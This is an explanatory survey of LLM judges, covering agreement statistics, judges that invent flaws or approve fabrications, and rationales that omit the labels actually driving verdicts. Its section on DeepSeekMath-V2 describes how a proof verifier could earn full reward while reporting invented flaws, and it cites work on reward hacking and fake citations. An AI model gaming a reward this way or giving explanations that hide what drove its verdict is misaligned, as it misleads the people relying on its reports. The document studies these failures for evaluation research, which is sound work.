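# Hallucination, inconsistency and bias in LLM judges, and how far decomposed instructions, detailed rubrics and human oversight correct them

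## What an LLM judge is and how its verdicts are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score, label or compare texts. The texts it judges, called candidates, mostly come from other language models, though some are written by people. The practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread quickly after 2023 because language models produce open-ended text faster than people can read it. It depends on the assumption that a judge's verdict is close to the one a competent person would give, and much of the research on judges examines when that assumption holds.

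### What goes in and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in describing an LLM judge as a function. The function takes the candidate, the criteria, a choice between judging candidates singly or together, and sometimes a reference answer (a known good answer for comparison). It returns a result, which is a score, a label or a ranking, and often a rationale explaining that result.

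Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. A customer asks when her late parcel will arrive and whether she can get a refund. The shop's records show that the parcel left the depot on Monday and is due on Thursday, and its policy allows refund claims within 14 days. The model writes: "Sorry for the delay! Your parcel left our depot on Monday and should arrive on Thursday. If it doesn't, you can claim a full refund within 30 days." The judge receives the customer's question, the records, the policy and this reply, with an instruction to score the reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and courtesy. It might return a 3, with the rationale that the reply is courteous and gives the right delivery day but misstates the refund period.

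That is pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one reply at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge would see two replies, say this one and a curter one with the correct refund period, and would pick the better or declare a tie. The practitioners' guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends pairwise judging for matters of taste, such as tone or persuasiveness, and single scores for matters of fact. Whether a reply contradicts the refund policy does not depend on the quality of another reply. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing fifty systems takes 1,225 pairs for every question.

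An LLM judge usually has only the information in its prompt. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer judges that can run checks and collect evidence before giving a verdict. Such a judge could look up the parcel's tracking record.

### Why judges took over, and where they work now

Earlier automatic metrics, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization, count the words and short phrases that a candidate shares with a reference answer. If the reference contains "you can claim a full refund within 14 days", the faulty reply scores higher than the correct answer "You have two weeks to ask for your money back", because the faulty reply differs from the reference only in the number, while the correct answer shares almost no words with it.

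Human graders rarely make that mistake, but they are slow and cost money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. To test this, they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They then compared GPT-4's choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%.

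Those two percentages did much to establish the method, but they somewhat overstate agreement because they exclude ties and every case in which GPT-4 reversed its choice when the two answers swapped places. With those cases included, agreement drops to 66%, compared with 63% among humans and 33% for random choice. Agreement also rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so a judge can look better or worse depending on which models are compared.

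The first large use of LLM judges was ranking chat models. Developers now also use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kind of answer that earns more. A calculator or a compiler can supply the reward for mathematics or code, but no such program can check a letter of advice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes how a judge can instead score each answer against a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score, with the score used as the reward. Developers also use judges to filter the synthetic text on which they train models.

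Finally, companies use judges to check products already in service. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 respondents with a deployed system who described their evaluation methods, 52% used LLM judges, 74% used human checking and 39% used both. The sample is small and leans toward the researchers' own networks. In the paper's interviews, every team that used a judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the doubtful responses and a random share of the rest.

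### Sampling and temperature

A judge is still a language model, and a language model writes by drawing lots. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, turns these numbers into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to them. Temperature, $T$, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw:

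$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1, a common default, the parcel judge might give the score 3 a probability of 60%, the score 4 a probability of 30%, and the score 2 the remaining 10%, so four runs in ten would produce a score other than 3. At temperature 0.5, those probabilities would be 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the judge gives a 3 every time, at least in principle. If the judge writes its rationale first, chance variation in the rationale also affects the score, because each sentence changes the score probabilities.

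### Agreement, corrected and uncorrected

The obvious check on a judge is to have people grade the same candidates and count how often the verdicts match. That share is the raw agreement. It can mislead badly when one label is much commoner than the other. Here are 100 of the shop's replies, with invented numbers:

| | Human: acceptable | Human: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 91 | 4 | 95 |
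| Judge: faulty | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 92 of 100 replies, so raw agreement is 0.92. But the judge catches only one of the five faulty replies, and a program that labelled every reply "acceptable" would score 0.95.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ as the observed agreement and $P_e$ as the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label,

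$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the table, $P_e$ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. The stamping program's kappa is exactly zero. If the judge and the human had each called half the replies faulty and again agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84. Researchers often describe kappa in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. In the version reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus of legal arguments, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are a convention and do not guarantee that a judge is good enough for a given job.

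Real data can be more lopsided than the invented table. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports that the judge Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one criterion but only −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity: agents hardly ever committed those two violations, so a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down although raw agreement was high. That explanation is sound, but it does not show that the judge is reliable. A judge meant to find rare faults has to be assessed on those faults, and a handful of cases is too few for that. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures, and the share of faulty candidates that the judge let through should be reported with them.

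Kappa in this form handles two raters and counts every disagreement equally. A weighted version handles ordered scores; with quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For larger groups of raters, many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales. For the table above, alpha also comes to 0.16.

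Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's *r* is calculated from the scores themselves, while Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are calculated from the order in which the scores rank the replies. All three range from −1 to 1, and none changes when the same amount is added to every score. If experts give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the judge and the experts disagree on the score of every reply.

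*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a milder case of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists at temperature 1. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct ones, but it credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and denied only 0.1% of those that were present. Anyone who used its totals to decide which answers pass would pass too many, and the correlation would not reveal this.

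### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with tests and scales, distinguishes reliability from validity. An instrument is reliable if it gives the same result when used again, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction by modeling the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term and noise. Averaging many runs reduces the noise but not the bias.

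A judge can give very steady verdicts and still miss changes that should alter them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the format, register or order of a sentence and should not have changed the verdict. Others made the claim overreach its evidence, for instance by dropping a "may" or by stretching a finding from one river basin to all basins, and should have changed it. Human annotators decided which edits altered the claim. With each judge set to be steady on the harmless edits, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of these but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge reached 56.1%. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better, and a judge that detects a change can still give the same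 score if its scale is coarse. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat steadiness as evidence of accuracy.

The same study gives reason to doubt that agreement with human votes proves a judge is valid. A simple predictor using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the answer people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible explanation, which Chen and colleagues could not confirm, is that people's preferences on these questions depend largely on length. Whatever the reason, a judge could achieve much of its agreement with people without understanding the answers.

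Some reliability statistics reflect the choice of answers to grade rather than the judge. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, and got 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for a fully correct set of verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on which answers were graded. Learning about the judge itself requires trusted labels or a deliberate change in its instructions.

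### How closely judges match experts

Researchers usually consider an LLM judge good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other on the same task. By this standard, the judge in *DeepSurvey* (2026), a project on automatically writing literature surveys, was nearly as good as another expert. Its average kappa with human experts was 0.65, and the experts' kappa with one another was 0.70.

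The broadest recent picture comes from medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 and gathered the figures for match with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

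These medians are respectable, but each is based on a tenth or less of the 134 studies. The three rows also come from different sets of studies, so the small drop from 0.83 to 0.78 doesn't measure how much correcting for chance lowers agreement. In one study that reported both, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

The task seems to explain much of the spread in agreement. Judges did well on narrow questions with firm criteria. One that checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries agreed with clinicians 89% of the time. On mental-health counselling, where the criteria are less firm, agreement was 73% in one study, and in another GPT-4o's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.48. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 had the lowest raw agreement, 0.66, on a fine-grained task of matching biomedical terms, while the older GPT-4o had the highest kappa, for rating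 the quality of medical images. Panels of several judges had some of the highest agreement, but their tasks had firm criteria, which may explain part of the result.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which human standard is used. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Small changes to the material can reduce agreement even more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts and 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

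Agreement varies by a similar amount within single studies, which averages don't show. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

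A low figure shows that something is wrong with a judge, but the problem could be any of three different kinds. Judge hallucination is a made-up statement by the judge about the candidate, the task or the world, such as a false complaint that the parcel reply gives no delivery day. Overlooking the false 30 days in that reply would be a different error, a missed hallucination. Run-to-run inconsistency means that the same judge gives different verdicts on repeated runs with the same prompt and candidate. Grading bias is an error in a constant direction, such as scoring every courteous reply a point too high, and averaging over repeated runs does not remove it.

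## Judges that invent flaws, quotations or facts

Hallucinations, or statements an LLM judge makes up, can do harm even when the score is right, because people act on the judge's rationale. An author might revise a paper to fix an invented flaw, or a developer might rewrite working code. *ConceptRM* (2026), a project on filtering automatic code-review comments, points out that language models' errors are persuasively worded. Junior developers may accept them, and senior ones lose time disproving them.

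The parcel reply can illustrate the different forms.

| What the judge writes | What is really there | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "The reply gives no delivery day." | The reply names Thursday. | Judge hallucination: invented flaw |
| "The reply offers a refund 'within 60 days'." | The reply has 30 days. | Judge hallucination: misquoted candidate |
| "Shop policy requires a voucher for late parcels." | The policy has no such rule. | Judge hallucination: invented fact used as a standard |
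| "The reply meets the criterion of persuasiveness." | The instructions contain no such criterion. | Judge hallucination: silently changed task |
| "'Within 30 days' means the money takes a month to arrive." | The 30 days are the time limit for a claim. | Misreading of a real passage |
| "The refund terms are correct." | The policy allows 14 days. | Missed hallucination |

In 2024, Curran and colleagues described a judge of clinical-trial designs that "solved" a matching task by altering it. Newer systems run a related risk when they restate a candidate before grading it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites each mathematical proof as self-contained modules and then checks them. The rewrite can depart from the original, in which case the model judges a different proof from the one submitted.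 The method includes an optional step in which the model compares the two versions and repairs the differences.

### Where misreading ends and invention begins

A workable way to tell a misreading from an invention is to look for the passage that prompted the judge's complaint. If there is one, the judge misread it, however badly, and anyone can check by rereading it. If no passage could have prompted the complaint, the judge made it up. This test sorts the examples in the table fairly easily, but real cases are harder to classify.

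False complaints that something is missing are the hardest to classify. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a project on recognizing AI-written peer reviews, labels a review's claim that a method "has not been evaluated on open-source LLMs" a hallucination if the paper reports such experiments. The reviewing model may have made this up or lost track of the experiments in a long text, and the output alone can't show which. It still seems sensible to count the claim as a hallucination, since the paper's authors face a false accusation either way.

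In code review, the difficulty is deciding what counts as support for a comment. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to a Java program that only affects whether the program waits while it fetches a user's record. The reviewing model flags a risk of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, because the code uses `getUserId()` directly. That name does appear in the code, but the change contains no query to exploit. The paper's formal rule treats a comment as hallucinated if even one of its claims lacks full support in the changed lines. The rule is easy to apply, but it is broader than judge hallucination as defined here, because a reviewer who knew the rest of the program could give a correct warning that the changed lines alone do not support.

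A judge can also be too strict without inventing flaws. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined why OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 proofs that experts accepted. In 94 cases, the judge treated a customary omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The omitted steps were really missing, but the judge gave them too much weight. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, wrongly rejected only 17 proofs, 12 because it was too strict and 5 because of a mismatch of interpretation. These two judges therefore seem to have invented very little when assessing valid proofs. This may not hold for flawed proofs, where an invented flaw is harder to notice because some criticism is warranted.

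### Correct scores with false reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a judge of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. The verifier lists the issues it finds in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. In reinforcement learning, the verifier then earned the reward

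$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output contains both an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

The reward under this formula does not depend on whether the listed issues exist. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because one step divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier that finds this step and answers 0.5 earns a reward of 1, but so does one that overlooks it, reports a missing case that the proof in fact covers, and answers 0.5. This loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because inventing a flaw in a flawless proof would normally lower the score below 1 and reduce the verifier's reward.

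To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added a second judge, the meta-verifier, which grades the verifier's analysis. Experts first rated a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues existed and whether they justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, with the same kind of reward for format and closeness. Its rating then entered the verifier's own reward as a third factor:

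$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

In the example, the verifier that invented a missing case now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 if the meta-verifier detects this, and the verifier that found the real flaw still gets 1. Because the factors multiply, a verifier whose score is half a point off earns at most 0.5, even if the flaws it describes are real.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality ratings, so the verifier may have learned partly to write analyses that the meta-verifier accepts. Blind expert ratings of analyses from before and after the change would have settled this.

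The method assumes that confirming a named issue is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues also relied on this assumption to automate the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analyzes each proof several times, and several meta-verifications check every analysis that reports a problem. A proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it if a majority of meta-verifications confirm enough of the analyses with that score. It receives a 1 if no reported issue is confirmed, and in the remaining cases the team discards the proof or sends it to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with experts, which is reassuring about the scores but less so about each listed issue.

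Kong and colleagues relied more directly on experts, who marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs. The researchers then scored eleven judges in two ways. The lenient score requires only that the judge's verdict match the experts'. The strict score also requires the judge to locate the error and explain it soundly. Another model, given the experts' notes, decided whether the judge had done so, and it agreed with human assessors in 96.7% of cases.

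GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs on the lenient count but 55.1% on the strict one, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across the eleven judges was 12.3 percentage points. Not all of these reasons were invented, because an analysis also fails the strict count if it names one real error but misses the fatal one.

Rewarding good rationales may also improve verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one version of a verifier on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and rationales. Even on the lenient count, the second version rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is about five proofs at most. In DeepSeekMath-V2, rewarding rationales did not change score accuracy. The main reason to check rationales is therefore to improve the rationales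 themselves. Even a rationale that describes the candidate accurately may have little to do with how the judge reached its score, for example when the score depends on an irrelevant label.

### How often the accusations are false

The proof assistant Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-122B at temperature zero to judge this. The model flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful to the informal original. Of those flags, 40 matched the human reviewers' labels and 38, nearly half, contradicted them. On formalized textbook exercises, the same judge flagged 799 statements and was right about 90% of the time.

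The graduate-level material is presumably harder, but that may not explain the whole fall from 90% to 51%. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common faults are, so a judge that flags just as readily will be wrong more often where faults are rarer. The figures do not show how many of the 38 false flags were inventions rather than misreadings or excessive strictness.

The human labels can also be wrong. Che and colleagues ran automatic searches for counterexamples and contradictions, and found two statements that humans had labelled faithful but that are false when *n* is zero. The searches flagged eight of the graduate-level statements, seven of them correctly. But across all the statements they caught no more than about 8% of the unfaithful ones, because most of those were consistent and true but about the wrong thing.

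The best evidence from human raters on false accusations outside mathematics comes from peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as correct if the issue existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct |
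|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms thus failed, a higher rate than a good human reviewer's but no higher than a poor one's. Kim and colleagues trace most of the failures to three weaknesses, none of which requires inventing anything: the AI reviewers have a limited grasp of a subfield's conventions, lose track of content across long papers and their supplements, and exaggerate minor issues. Criticisms that no human reviewer had raised were correct about as often as the rest (81.8% against 84.4%), so a criticism's originality is a poor sign that it is hallucinated.

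These percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. When two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms, they agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Much of the gap arises because incorrect criticisms were rare, but the scientists still often disagreed about which ones were incorrect.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found lower rates with a different method. They ran twelve reviewing systems on unaltered copies of 30 recent preprints and counted the clearly false complaints. Excluding two small open-weight reviewers, every system stayed below 9% on the astrophysics papers and most stayed below 10% on the machine-learning papers, where the worst reached 22.7%. General criticisms were false 3% of the time, but mathematical ones were false 30% of the time in astrophysics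 and 67% in machine learning.

The lower totals do not show that these reviewers were more truthful than the ones Kim and colleagues tested. Kim and colleagues counted unclear complaints as failures, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues set ambiguous ones aside. Zubeldia's team also left most decisions about what was false to language models. A module of SKEPTHICAL, the team's own reviewing system and one of the twelve under test, judged the mathematical complaints. The team's only human check covered one paper and did not examine false alarms.

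Their results also show why the percentage of complaints that are false should be reported with the raw counts. With a longer, more detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about the machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total complaints fell from 131 to 69.

Few studies report such rates. Zubeldia and colleagues compared eleven earlier reviewing systems and benchmarks and judged that only one had been fully tested on clean papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71, but did not measure false alarms. For code review, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that their detector of hallucinated comments reached an F1 score of 0.85 on projects at the software company Atlassian. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with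 the share of hallucinations caught, so it doesn't show how often the reviewing model invents things.

### Made-up content that judges let through

A judge can also fail by approving what the candidate made up. *CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with model-written diagnoses of rare diseases. Four judges scored 142 outputs that medical experts had scored 0.25 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge saw the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis. A judge's score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

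| Judge | Failures with a usable score | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |

In one case the candidate's reasoning contained signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. The experts gave the diagnosis zero, while the automated judges gave it full marks even though the correct answer was in their prompt. Ajmal and colleagues attribute the error to fluent, well-organized writing. HuatuoGPT, the only judge trained specifically for medicine, approved every failure it scored.

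All four judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their results should not be taken to represent current frontier models. The test set contains only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have looked perfect. Although Ajmal and colleagues call the last column a "hallucination approval rate", a low expert score can reflect weak reasoning as well as made-up content.

More capable models still miss fabrications when the evidence lies outside the prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in papers, including false statements about cited works that ranged from a slightly wrong value to a reversed conclusion. On the astrophysics papers, SKEPTHICAL, which has to open the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these false statements, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. On the machine-learning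 papers, several systems caught nearly 60% without opening any sources, probably because the models had learned that literature in training. Giving a judge access to the evidence may therefore achieve little unless the system requires the judge to read it.

### Checking quotations by program

The easiest defence against judge hallucination is to require an exact quotation with every complaint and have a program search for it in the candidate. If the judge attributes "within 60 days" to the parcel reply, the search fails and the program can discard the complaint or send it back. Barkallah and colleagues used such a check when building an answer key from mathematicians' referee reports. GPT-5.5 had to quote the proof verbatim for each error it extracted, and the team confirmed that every quotation matched the text exactly.

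A search of this kind catches misquotations and invented passages with near certainty, but it doesn't test whether an objection to a real passage is sound. The false warning of SQL injection would pass, because `getUserId()` does appear in the code. When Barkallah and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to find errors in 16 research-level proofs and quote each offending passage, about a quarter of its objections matched nothing that the expert referees had found. Kim and colleagues also required AI reviewers to support their criticisms with quotations, and up to 18% of those criticisms still failed. Neither experiment included a version without quotations, so the number of false complaints that the requirement prevents is unknown.

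When a judge complains about missing content, it has no passage to quote. A program that discarded every complaint without a quotation would remove the false claim that the parcel reply gives no delivery day, but it would also remove true complaints about gaps. That would be a serious loss, because omissions can be hard to detect. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors, and all seven were omissions. A better rule is to require the judge to state what it looked for, and then have a second judge or a person search the candidate for it.

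Detecting invented outside facts requires searching beyond the candidate, which is much less reliable than matching strings. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automatic verification of citations agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The program could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases, or tell whether a real work supports the claim made about it. The study therefore passed 31,980 doubtful citations to a judge with web search.

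Automatically checking whether a quotation supports a claim takes another language model, because the check depends on meaning. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, uses a judge that is allowed to use only the quotation as evidence. The judge rates the claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted, and a contradiction on one point overrides support on all the others. Its role is similar to the meta-verifier's role for proofs, and like the meta-verifier it can misread or invent things itself, so someone has to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

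## When a judge's explanation does not match its verdict

Every sentence in a judge's rationale can be true without explaining the verdict. Suppose the shop adds a line to the judge's prompt saying that a senior employee wrote the parcel reply, and the score rises from 3 to 4. The judge's rationale for the 4 might be that the reply is courteous and gives the right delivery day. Both were also true when the score was 3, and the rationale doesn't mention the added line, which caused the change.

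In that example, the judge fits an explanation to a verdict that something else caused. A judge can also describe a serious fault correctly and then ignore it when scoring. It might call the wrong refund period a critical error and still give a 4, although the rubric allows at most a 2 for such an error.

Checking whether a rationale is true detects neither problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated explanations of why someone's request had been denied. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. But only some of the explanations named facts that would have reversed the decision if changed. Given one explanation that did and one that didn't, the ratings would favor the one that did only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

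### Verdicts that move with irrelevant labels

Nobody can read off from a rationale what caused a verdict, but it is possible to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict moves. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, built a test on this idea. They call a judge cue-invariant if its verdicts and explanations stay the same when irrelevant information changes and the texts do not:

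$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Here $X$ stands for the texts, $C$ for the irrelevant cue, $r$ for the judge's ranking, $e$ for its explanation, and $\phi$ for any measurable property of the explanation. Cue invariance is necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient, because a judge could ignore every label and still give reasons that had no effect on its verdict.

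The test used 1,000 summaries of texts on subjects including business and mathematics. Five small open-weight models, run at temperature 0, judged two summaries at a time and could declare a tie. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The researchers then labelled one summary as a language model's work and the other as the work of an older program that copies sentences from the source. In other tests, they swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges, or swapped them and then told the judge the correct ones. The table shows the results for a plain prompt, which asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The middle columns show how often, out of 1,000 comparisons, the judge preferred the summary originally labelled as a language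 model's.

| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges | Verdict changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

The judges split their choices about evenly without labels but leaned heavily to one side with them, so the labels affected their verdicts. Swapping the labels did not reverse the preference, so the judges were not simply favoring whichever summary carried the language-model label. The paper does not convincingly explain this result.

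The last column shows that Mistral and Zephyr abandoned their choice in about four out of five cases after the correction, even though they had chosen the same summary every time under both the original and the swapped labels. Their new verdicts were ones they never gave when they saw the original labels from the start. They may have been reacting to being corrected rather than to the content of the correction.

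The effect also has limits. When the two summaries were identical, the judges declared a tie at least 97.6% of the time despite the labels. When a language model's summary was paired with a much weaker extractive one, they almost always chose the language model's.

The evidence that the explanations changed is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues measured how far the explanation's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, shifted in cases where the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (opposite directions), the average shift was 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge. That is implausibly large for two explanations of the same choice, since embeddings at right angles would score only 0.5, and the same measure never exceeded 0.28 in the paper's other tests. The researchers also checked whether explanations leaned toward the favored label. The highest average was about 0.43,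 where 0.5 means no lean, so this does not show that the explanations followed the labels.

### Rationales that omit the label

A simpler check is to count how often a judge's rationale mentions the label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* with six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They labelled the texts with invented details about the author or date, swapped the labels within each pair, and measured how much the judges' choices shifted.

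When Claude 3 Haiku judged pairs of stories, it chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when the labels dated the first to 2025 and the second to 1950 than when the dates were swapped. None of its rationales mentioned the date. The same swap shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points, and its rationales did not mention the date either. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier and smaller test, also found that rationales never mentioned the labels. Some of the shift on factual answers may be defensible, because a recent date can be a sensible reason to trust such an answer, but someone reading the rationale would still not know that the date had influenced the verdict.

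Rationales can also mention a factor that had little or no effect on the verdict. When judging factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, and Gemma-3-27B did so in 25%. Yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved their choices by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. Whether a rationale mentions a label therefore doesn't prove whether the label affected the verdict. These models are old by late 2026, and newer judges may disclose more.

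### Explaining before or after the verdict

Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judge models to give their choice before their reason. A language model writes its tokens in order, so a reason written after the choice cannot have caused it, although the model may have done hidden reasoning beforehand. The obvious fix is to ask for the reason first.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two open-weight judges check medical and scientific answers against rubrics, with the explanation written either before or after the verdict. Another model decided whether each explanation supported its verdict. Explanations written after the verdict supported it more often in seven of eight settings, probably because the judge was fitting its explanation to a verdict it had already given. A close match is therefore not evidence that the explanation produced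 the verdict.

Asking for the verdict first also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes an inaccurate explanation first, the error carries over into the verdict.

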